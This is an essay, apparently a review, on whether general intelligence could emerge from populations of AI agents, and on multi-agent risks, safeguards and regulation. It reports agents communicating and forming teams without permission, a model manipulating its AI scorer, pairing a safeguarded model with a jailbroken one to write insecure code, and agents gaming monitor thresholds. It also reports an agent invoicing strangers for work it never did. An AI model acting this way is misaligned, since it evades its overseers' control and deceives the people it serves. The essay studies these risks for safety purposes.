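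Argon's lead over Sol and Astra also suggests that organisation matters, since all three groups had the same number of queries and Argon did slightly worse than the other two when its agents worked alone. Planning probably helped it avoid wasted tests. The functions always gave the same output for the same input, so repeating another agent's test added no information. If five agents each spend three of their eight queries on the same three points, the group has only 28 different observations instead of 40. Copies of one model seem especially likely to start with the same points. The Argon agents therefore solved a real coordination problem, but a single agent with all 40 queries wouldn't have had that problem.

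### A note in a folder

Announcing a message board is a strong hint that someone else might read it, so Eichhorn and colleagues also removed the board and put a note in a shared folder. The note, from a fictitious "Agent 006", asked to exchange observations. They didn't tell the agents about the folder or about each other. Sol and Astra agents left messages in the folder in every run with four or eight queries. No Luna agent replied, although 149 of the 150 came across the note. Some Fable agents rejected the request as irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy.

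The agents in this experiment could turn an invitation into a working exchange, but when the folder was empty, none of them tried to communicate. Their instructions had also told them to explore the whole workspace and read what they found, so finding the invitation didn't require initiative either.

*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) defines self-direction as the ability to act unprompted or to decline a prompt to act. By that definition, the Fable agents that read the note and decided not to reply showed as much self-direction as the Sol agents that answered.

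Agents may also have learned to cooperate in training, even if nobody tells them to on a particular task. OpenAI lets some agents delegate work to others during training, and it believes that the unauthorised communication among its agents began as a generalisation from this. If so, a developer can unintentionally produce self-organising agents by training agents to work in teams it designed.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

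Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and seemed to show self-organisation on a huge scale. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents and describes their interactions as having no human participants.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt this description. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time. The news site 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

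Li used the timing of posts to separate what agents began from what people prompted. The software behind these agents wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

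This method probably misses some autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. Its ratio will be √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if it posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. An agent that posts half the time will have a ratio of about 0.71 and fall into the unclear group. But the ratio can't exceed 1, so it's harder to explain the human-influenced group this way, unless agents tend to post in bursts.

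Li also traced six phenomena that had spread widely, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one came from the platform's design, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. The agents that seemed autonomous interacted very little. When one commented on another's post, the other almost never commented in return.

An agent that posts on a schedule is still following human instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, although some leave it more freedom than others. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that hard limits in the platform's instructions changed agents' behaviour overnight, while agents mostly ignored softer guidance. The agents also rarely argued with one another.

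Other researchers found more signs of social life. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over four million posts and found that activity and popularity were distributed much as they are in human online communities. This is weak evidence of organisation, because simple processes can produce the same patterns. *MoltNet* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the norms of particular communities, and objected when others broke them. But *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that public posts alone can't show how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its own decisions and how much from its user's prompts.

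Moltbook's agents had no shared task, so there was also no collective result to compare with what one agent could have done alone. We therefore can't learn much from Moltbook's size about whether populations of agents are more capable than their members.

### Agreeing on a letter

Self-organisation is easier to measure in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). A program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see only its last five rounds, and the instructions didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models, the whole population settled on one letter within about 15 rounds. The fourth model took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed on a letter.

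Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models could be reproducing the results of published experiments. When they showed models the rules, most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best strategy. The original researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model they asked believed it was playing against one partner. If agents had always kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would have stayed divided. So the agents must have responded to the partners they met.

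The reply is convincing, but the game requires very little intelligence. Flint Ashery and colleagues compared their results with a standard mathematical model in which agents remember words and, after a match, drop all but the matching one. These agents can't reason, yet they reach agreement in much the same way.

Groups could also develop a preference that their members lacked. When agents running on Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in their first round. This is indistinguishable from an even split, so testing one agent at the start would not have revealed the preference. By the third round, the share had risen to 56.3%, because the agents reacted differently to earlier successes and failures depending on the letter. This small difference grew as agents met others who already favoured M.

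In a larger version, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations of up to about 10,000 agents. As the populations grew, the outcome became more predictable, until every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. This counts against the hope that adding more copies of a model will by itself lead to new ideas.

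Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the game with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Ten usually formed conventions, largely because copies of a model already favoured the same names. When each agent saw the names in a different order, seven of the eight models tested still reached agreement every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Trivial details could also change the results. One model formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agents' persona, but never when a table gave the same information.

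### Cooperation between different agents

In the naming game, any letter works as long as every agent uses it. The function-fitting agents had a harder problem, but they were still identical copies with the same number of queries, and they mostly needed one another's observations. In a patchwork AGI, agents would also have to find others with the skills they lack and judge their work. Eichhorn and colleagues didn't mix models or give agents unequal budgets, so their experiment can't show whether agents do this. They didn't test, for example, whether a model that stays silent among its own copies would answer a different model.

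*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that when different models play a naming game together, the stronger model's choice takes over. This is harmless when every choice is equally good, but it suggests a difficulty for a patchwork. The agent with the right answer may be a specialist that is weaker at almost everything else, and the group would still have to accept its answer.

A group can also coordinate well around a mistake. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares agents that cooperated without permission to people who improvise ways of communicating in a disaster. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, these agents had difficult tasks to finish and a reason to work together. Simon warns that their ability to coordinate does not mean the beliefs guiding them are true. OpenAI also says its agents were not "a perfectly coherent intelligence" and sometimes interfered with each other's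 work.

Self-organisation can still make agents much more effective at a task they already know how to attempt, as it did for Argon. But this doesn't show general ability, because the function-fitting experiment covered only one narrow kind of task and the naming game was even easier. The team of agents that proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture did far harder work, but a mathematician guided them.

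## What would each view mean for catastrophic risk?

A company that trains one powerful model can test it before release and hold it back if the results are alarming. Nobody would get that chance if general ability appeared in a population of limited agents instead. Each developer would have tested its own agent and correctly concluded that it was limited, but no test would have covered the combination, because it wouldn't exist until customers connected the agents. Tomašev and colleagues add that a patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival, so people might not recognise it at first.

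Tests of single models already miss some dangerous combinations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in writing code with security holes, which paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with a weaker Llama model whose safeguards the experimenters had bypassed. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time, because the capable model did the difficult, innocent-looking parts and the weaker one did the rest. A person, not the models, arranged this collaboration, but a developer could have tested either model thoroughly without learning what the pair could do.

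Holding anyone responsible would also be hard. A group of agents could make a dangerous chemical through a series of steps that each look harmless, with every agent working for a different owner. Tomašev and colleagues think company law offers a model, since it can hold a firm liable instead of its individual employees. But unlike a firm, a loose network of agents has no registered name or assets that a court can seize, unless the law requires them.

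### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify group failures by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that leaves some of them worse off than necessary, without making the others any better off. Collusion is cooperation that the rest of us don't want, as when competing firms keep prices high.

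To illustrate miscoordination, they trained one model to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. For conflict, they cite a test in which language models shared fishing grounds, pastures and the right to pollute. Even the best models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of cases. For collusion, they cite German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

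None of this is a catastrophe, and the language models in these tests are now old. But the same failures would matter far more in a power grid or an army. In one war game that Hammond and colleagues describe, AI agents controlled eight countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts even when they had peaceful options.

There is much less evidence that a group could acquire dangerous goals of its own. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of this possibility speculative, and it is the only part of their risk analysis without a case study. OpenAI's agents later formed teams without permission in the July 2026 incident, but a team that pursues its members' existing tasks isn't a new agent with its own aims.

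### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for a marketplace in which agents trade with one another:

- **Market design** sets the rules of trade. Every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner, for example, and pays a deposit that it loses if it behaves maliciously.
- **Baseline agent safety** requires each agent to resist manipulation and to have a reliable off switch before it may enter.
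- **Monitoring** uses people and software to look for new dangers while the market runs.
- **Regulation** adds liability, insurance and limits on how much power any group of agents can accumulate.

They expect every layer to fail sometimes and acknowledge that these failures need to be largely uncorrelated. One danger could defeat all the layers at once, perhaps because the monitoring software shares a weakness with the agents it watches. Adding more layers with the same weakness wouldn't help, just as adding votes from copies of one model doesn't correct the errors those copies share.

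One measure in the first layer is a circuit breaker, which stock exchanges already use. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes before a pause in trading. High-speed trading programs probably didn't start the crash, but they contributed to it. In a market of agents, software would track how often agents trade, how much computing one group controls and how quickly new tools appear. If one of these figures crossed a threshold, the breaker could charge particular agents more or slow them down. In an emergency, it could pause all non-essential activity until investigators had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

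Agents might learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues want the triggers to change and remain secret. A circuit breaker is also much better at catching sudden changes than slow ones, so a population that became generally capable over two years might never trip it.

The search for "intelligence cores" is meant to catch slower changes too. Investigators would map the network, with a point for each agent and a line between agents that communicate. They would look for a cluster that stays together and exchanges a lot of information, especially if it becomes much better at solving problems and starts to accumulate resources. This is harder than finding a group of friends on a social network, because owners can copy or delete agents and agents can create helpers, so the cluster may survive after every original member has gone.

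Investigators also couldn't tell from a map of messages whether a cluster of 500 agents was becoming a general intelligence or only reconciling invoices, so they would have to test what the cluster could do. If general ability arose in something more like a market than a corporation, there might be no core group of agents to find.

### Doubts about insulation and human checking

Tomašev and colleagues want to separate the agents' market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. They recognise that this conflicts with the market's purpose, because agents are valuable for their ability to affect the outside world. Every channel that lets agents do this could also let a dangerous capability escape. They therefore settle for a partly open sandbox with a gate on each channel.

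People would check the agents' consequential actions, but the paper warns that a capable system might manipulate or overwhelm the checkers. If the agents took a million such actions a day and each check took one minute, the market would need more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Even people who have time to check may defer to the machine. In 2003, the operators of an American missile defence system had a minute to override it but trusted it, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people on board.

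I would be less worried about these gaps if the market existed. Agents already work on the open internet, and somebody would have to persuade their owners to move them into it. Safety checks cost money, so careful owners could lose customers to careless ones. If the market succeeded, whoever ran its identity register and off switches would have enormous power. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture these controls.

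### Roles instead of virtues

Evans and colleagues rely less on making each agent good. They compare today's main method of alignment, in which people rate a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child, and think it can't scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, which would give agents defined roles like those in a courtroom. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring system for discrimination, and a court's AI might check another branch of government's risk assessments. People would remain part of these institutions.

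Tomašev and colleagues also use roles and outside checks, but they still require every agent to be aligned. That seems wise, because roles alone don't guarantee good judgment. If a court's judge, lawyers and jurors all run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which the Australian government commissioned, describes a group of agents in which one invented a contact list and another created an empty file for it. The others decided the file was corrupted and tried to recover 93 contacts, even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

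Agents might also attack or collude with their checkers. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents that described how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when the researchers said the scorer was another model, and never when they said the scorer was human.

Dividing work among agents could still make AI safer if people do it deliberately. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend building systems from agents with strict limits on what they can know and do. For example, an agent that can read both private data and untrusted websites should not also be able to send messages to outsiders. They warn that an orchestrator with unlimited access would bring back the single powerful system they want to avoid. Their proposal is a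 good argument for designed groups, but it is less reassuring about groups that nobody designed.

### What worries the other camp

Farrell and colleagues put different dangers first. One is concentrated power. A few companies own the largest models and can profit from other people's writing, while the people who supply the data or are judged using AI lose influence. Another is lost information. Officials may focus on what models make easy to see and neglect the rest, much as market prices can leave out the harm from carbon emissions.

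Farrell and colleagues also worry that models could make culture more uniform, because models work best on what is common. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which people pick up patterns from models' output and then write text that shapes later models. But Farrell and colleagues think the groups of debating models they propose could make culture more varied.

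Finally, models could damage the institutions that produce knowledge. Cheap digital distribution has already hurt local newspapers and academic journals. Earlier technologies led to protections such as peer review, libel law and deposit insurance, but only because people worked hard to create them.

Farrell and colleagues say that talk of AGI "actively distracts" from these problems. They have a point about priorities, since a law aimed only at a future superintelligence would not help a newspaper that is closing now. But they don't show that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, and some measures address both.

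A system can also cause a catastrophe without being a mind. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials exaggerated harvests, the state took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out that even social networks, a less advanced technology, have contributed to violence and, in some cases, genocide. Farrell and colleagues could accept this, because their own examples include the 2008 financial crisis. But even if they are right that large models aren't intelligent agents, extreme risks aren't limited to hypothetical future systems.

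### Precautions that don't depend on who is right

Tying agents to legal owners, reporting accidents and putting circuit breakers in financial markets make sense on both views. Using a variety of models does too, because it reduces both shared failures and cultural uniformity. AI Frontiers reports that an August 2026 workshop produced proposals for agent IDs and for limits on agents in financial systems, which would make it harder for rogue agents to acquire large sums of money. Tests for collusion are also useful on both views, since even simple pricing algorithms can keep prices high.

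Searching for intelligence cores makes sense only if a population of agents might become generally intelligent. Someone who rejects that possibility would have little reason to fund the search, and good reason to fear a central authority that can watch every agent's messages. Protecting the incomes of reporters and researchers, by contrast, is a safety measure mainly if the cultural technology view is right and models depend on people to discover new things. If agents could make those discoveries themselves, the case for protecting those incomes would rest more on fairness.

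### What the rules of 2026 cover

Governments have started to recognise the risks of groups of AI agents, but mostly in guidance. Srinivasan (2026) describes Singapore's framework of January 2026 as the first from a government specifically for agentic systems. According to Nugteren, the framework notes that one agent's mistakes can quickly spread to others. The Australian report goes further and starts from the premise that safe agents don't necessarily make a safe system. It distinguishes groups that one organisation controls, groups that several organisations govern under shared rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. It also identifies risks that nobody can currently control. However, the report is an analysis and has no legal force.

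The European Union comes closest to covering groups of agents in law. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) reports that draft guidance from the European Commission would treat AI systems linked for one use, such as sorting job applications, as a single high-risk system. The guidance might cover a group that an employer assembles for a known purpose, but it fits a spontaneous network much less well. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most agents fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, and that no liability framework covers harm a group causes when no single agent's action is harmful.

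According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A group of agents could contribute to any of these, but the code has no separate category for groups. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* still calls the code a promising start.

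Forkast reports that neither of California's two main laws in this area creates rules specifically for agents. One requires large developers to report on safety, and the other prevents companies from blaming the AI for harm. A federal bill introduced in June 2026 doesn't address agents' particular risks either.

The companies' own safety frameworks may have the same gap. In September 2026, the notice for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* described current governance and risk management frameworks as unprepared for the risks that arise when different organisations' agents interact. That description was general, so an individual company could be an exception. But even a company that tested its own agents together would need its competitors' cooperation to test them with other companies' agents.

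## Which observations would tell the two views apart?

Better evidence for one view or the other would help people decide whether to fund a search for intelligence cores. Much of what people cite as evidence, however, fits both views equally well. Bayes' rule shows why that makes it nearly useless:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | population view) / P(observation | cultural technology view).

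A fluent conversation between AI agents does little to tell the two views apart. Models learn from many human conversations, so fluency is likely under either view. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between the views, and the probability of seeing a fluent conversation is 0.95 under the population view and 0.94 under the cultural technology view. Reading one raises the reader's confidence in the population view from 50% to 50.3%.

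A high score on an exam that resembles the training data does little to tell the two views apart. Huge economic effects don't help much either, because print and markets had them too. Failures can also be uninformative. An agent that can't run a shop is consistent with the patchwork hypothesis, which predicts that individual agents will be limited.

The two views conflict only if a sceptic also claims that no number of interacting large models can replace the people Farrell and colleagues say institutions depend on. A sceptic who claims this has to make predictions about populations of models, which experiments can check.

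### More agents, same budget

Experimenters could collect several hundred kinds of task that people routinely do, from settling an insurance claim to planning a funeral, and keep them secret. They would then run populations of one, two, four, eight and eventually hundreds of agents, and count how many kinds of task each population can do reliably. The total budget would grow with the population, because a fixed total would leave too little for each agent in a large group. A million tokens split among a thousand agents, for example, is only 1,000 each. For each population size, the experimenters would also give a single agent the same total budget as the whole population, and that agent should be able to write notes and clear its context.

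The sceptic expects the range of tasks the population can do to level off near everything its members can do individually. The patchwork hypothesis predicts that this range will keep widening as agents with new skills join and will come to include tasks no member could do alone.

Showing that no member can do a task takes many attempts. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Each member therefore needs the population's whole budget and the same means of picking out a good answer.

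The main confound is that a very capable orchestrator might be doing most of the work itself. Experimenters could check this by testing the orchestrator alone with the specialists' tools. Existing matched-budget studies compare scores on a few fixed benchmarks, so they don't show whether a group keeps gaining new abilities.

### Information that no member holds

When a group solves a problem, one member may already have known the answer. Information theory offers a way to check. Let A and B be two random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the answer Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. One agent sees only A and another sees only B.

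| A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever value of A an agent sees, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(A;Y) = 0. Likewise, I(B;Y) = 0. But A and B together determine Y, so I(A,B;Y) = 1 bit.

Real groups are rarely this clear-cut. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend splitting the total into four parts:

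I(A,B;Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source, while synergistic information is available only from both together. The information in A alone is the redundant part plus the part unique to A, and likewise for B. Together with the equation for the total information, that makes three equations with four unknowns, so researchers need an extra rule. One common rule sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y). For the exclusive-or, this makes the redundant and unique parts zero and leaves one synergistic bit. If both agents instead hold a copy of the answer, the whole bit is redundant. Riedl and Rosas argue that clones can't complement each other unless something differentiates them, such as different contexts or roles.

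In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied such measures to groups of ten agents in a guessing game. Each agent named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or each other's guesses, and the only feedback they received was "too high" or "too low". If all ten respond to "too high" by lowering their guess by five, the total falls by 50 and may overshoot, so the group has to find complementary responses.

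Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions: plain instructions, a different persona for each agent, and personas plus an instruction to think about what other agents might do. He tested whether two agents' guesses together predicted their next guesses in a way that neither guess did alone. He also tested whether the group's error predicted its own next value better than the individual guesses did when their separate predictive contributions were added up. He found synergy on both measures in all three conditions. On the second, however, only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual 5% significance test, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups.

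Success rates were similar in all three conditions. Synergy and redundancy together predicted success, but neither did alone. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both complementary roles and a shared goal. He doesn't claim that groups beat single agents at this game, and there is no reason to expect them to, because one agent in control of the total could find the target by repeatedly halving the range.

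These measures have other limits. Riedl used a single task and looked mostly at pairs of agents, an approach that can miss information that appears only when three or more agents combine what they know. Riedl and Rosas add that no rule for redundancy is best in every case, and that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources. Most importantly, synergy isn't general intelligence. A simple electronic gate that computes the exclusive-or has synergy, and Riedl notes that even basic models of contagion can have this kind of structure. In the test with hundreds of tasks, the measure could help show whether a success came from combining what several agents knew, but only counting tasks would show how general the group was.

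### A population on its own

Another experiment would give a population of agents an automated chemistry laboratory and then cut off new text, advice and problems from humans. Every so often, the researchers would hand the population's records to fresh agents and test whether they could do things that the first generation couldn't. For comparison, a second population would lose its records after every generation, and a single agent would work with the same total budget.

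The population needs access to the physical world even though it has no contact with people. Agents in a sealed computer could still prove theorems, but they could never find the melting point of a new alloy, and that failure would not be evidence about whether they can learn.

If Evans and colleagues are right, knowledge should keep growing, probably faster in large and varied populations. The sceptic expects progress at first, while the agents work out what the human record already implies, and then a plateau or a decline as nobody notices the errors.

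A short run can't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose one population can learn at most 1,000 facts and closes 1% of the remaining gap in each generation, while another learns ten facts per generation forever. After ten generations, the first knows 96 facts and the second knows 100. After 300, they know 951 and 3,000.

It is also hard to tell new knowledge from knowledge that was already in the models' weights. Testing agents on an invented chemistry, with rules that appear in no book, would solve this problem, but people would have written the rules, so a plateau might just mean that the agents had found them all. Liu's chains of agents, which learned invented games from reliable feedback, come closest to this design, but they lasted only eight lives.

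### Models that have never read about the future

If a model trained only on text from 1911 or earlier derived general relativity, it could not be recalling the theory, which Einstein arrived at in 1915. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model could do this, as Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) note in *Introducing talkie*.

The sceptic expects a model trained only on old text to summarise the physics of its day, and perhaps to connect known results, but not to produce a fundamentally new idea. The population argument implies little about a single model. Researchers could test it by giving one such model and a population of them the same budget and seeing whether the population gets further.

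The choice of discovery matters. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers depended on reasoning, so a model trained only on earlier texts might in principle reach the same ideas. But however well it reasoned, a model trained only on texts up to 1913 could not work out exactly what was in Tutankhamun's tomb, which archaeologists opened in 1922.

Several teams have built models from old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared some of them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

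| Model | Text up to | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.22 billion | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Levine and colleagues suggest testing talkie on later inventions, such as the helicopter and the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942, but they report no results. They did test whether models without any knowledge of digital computers could learn the programming language Python from a few examples. Given 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, and larger models did better, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie saw a function that encoded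 a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understood inverse functions. The result is encouraging, but it falls far short of what Turing's paper achieved.

The main confound is leakage of modern information into the training data. Old books often have modern introductions, and some documents carry the wrong date. Despite filtering, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Training a model to answer questions can also leak modern ideas, because developers often use a modern model to write or grade the answers. Luo and colleagues therefore built TypewriterLM's training answers from old documents, and allowed only words from the source passage and a short list of function words. They also measured how well the model predicted descriptions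 of historical events. It predicted them less well for events after the cutoff, as expected, but this doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

The experimenter can also give the answer away in the question. "Could matter bend space?" contains much of the discovery, so questions should describe only what puzzled people at the time. Allowing many guesses also weakens the test. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) places discoveries on a narrow frontier of conjectures, where they can be hard to tell from hallucinations. If a model produces a thousand theories and one of them is relativity, the historian who picks it out has made much of the discovery. A fair test would have the model rank its ideas and would count only the top few.

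For now, a failure would mean little because these models are so weak. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old text gets only 30% of the benefit of training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion words and word fragments, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far behind those that produced new mathematics in 2026, which also benefited from reinforcement learning. Giving an old-text model similar training would require thousands of problems and checks that don't reveal anything discovered later.

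### Games without instructions

Farrell and colleagues predict that large models will do worst in situations unlike anything in their training data. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this by giving players no rules or stated goal, so they have to work out both by trying things. The score compares the number of actions they need with a human baseline. In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1%.

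That changed within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

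These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. The standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. A provider's own setup can also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense older parts of the context. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard scores for three of the models below, and ARC Prize gives the one for GPT-6 Astra:

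| Model | Highest score | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much this matters. A player who forgets why it made its last move is at a disadvantage, so the higher scores are probably a better measure of what an agent can learn. The lower scores measure how much a model can do with only its own notes.

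*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that learned each game by testing ideas with short runs of actions and writing confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training its weights on the test games. Farrell's point that contact with reality doesn't directly update a large model therefore still applies to the weights, but an agent can revise the beliefs it records in files.

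The results count against the claim that models can't explore an unfamiliar environment and learn how it works. A defender of that claim can answer that people designed the games, and that developers could have trained models on the public ones or on imitations. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Working out how to use an unfamiliar physical machine, without a manual or a score, would be a harder test.

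These results don't support the patchwork hypothesis either, since single agents were enough. Testing it would require a game that single agents can't win with the same budget as a group. If a group won that game, researchers would need to repeat the comparison across many unrelated games before calling the group general.

### An organisation without its people

An experiment could use a company with forty similar branches, each run by ten people and a hundred agents. In ten randomly chosen branches, agents take over everything the people did. In another ten, new employees replace the old ones, to control for the decline any office suffers when it loses everyone with experience. The remaining twenty carry on as before. Over the next year, researchers record what each branch can still do, especially after something unexpected, such as a new law or a supplier's bankruptcy.

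The sceptic expects the branches without people to handle routine work for a while and then fail to notice when conditions change. If the patchwork hypothesis is right, a large enough group of agents will reassign the work and recover. If the branches with new employees struggle as much as those without people, the problem is lost experience rather than the absence of people.

Physical and legal work is another confound, since a branch might collapse only because agents can't carry boxes or sign a lease. The company could keep a few people who only follow the agents' instructions, like the family members who acted out Simon's program from cards. But people often help without being asked, and the researchers would have to prevent that.

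A café in Stockholm shows how difficult this would be. The AI safety start-up Andon Labs put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge, while people served the customers. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that after about a month the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The agent arranged electricity, permits and job adverts, but it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish required. When it forgot to order bread, the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. Some of the spending went on setup costs, and no human manager ran a similar café for comparison.

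Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* removed all human help. Three models each started five online businesses. Each business had $1,000 to start with and could create sub-agents (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money, with an average loss of $89 for OpenAI's model, $203 for Anthropic's and $256 for Google's. OpenAI's businesses came first without selling anything, while Anthropic's made 11 sales, so the ranking mostly reflected how little each model spent. Most people would also struggle to make a profit from a new business in 77 hours, so the test needed a human comparison.

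Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar 72-hour trial that produced no revenue. One agent sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and almost all the agents chose to sleep for most of the trial. These trials suggest that agents are still poor at running a business alone. But they tested new firms with no established customers or routines, so they don't show what an existing organisation could do after its people left.

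### What would count as losing?

Either side could redefine its terms so that none of the five tests could prove it wrong. Supporters of the population argument could call a group "general" as soon as it did many kinds of office work, or count the people who had to help it as members. If a single model succeeded, they could say that its reasoning was a society of thought and therefore a population. Defenders of the cultural technology view could call any discovery a recombination of human culture, and treat every laboratory, game or proof checker as "cultural" because people built it. Their claim would then be true of any AI that people could make, so it would no longer predict anything.

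Someone might reasonably revise their definition after concluding from ARC-AGI-3 that closed games are less demanding than they had thought. But the new definition should rule out some future result, and its supporters should say which one before anybody runs the experiment.

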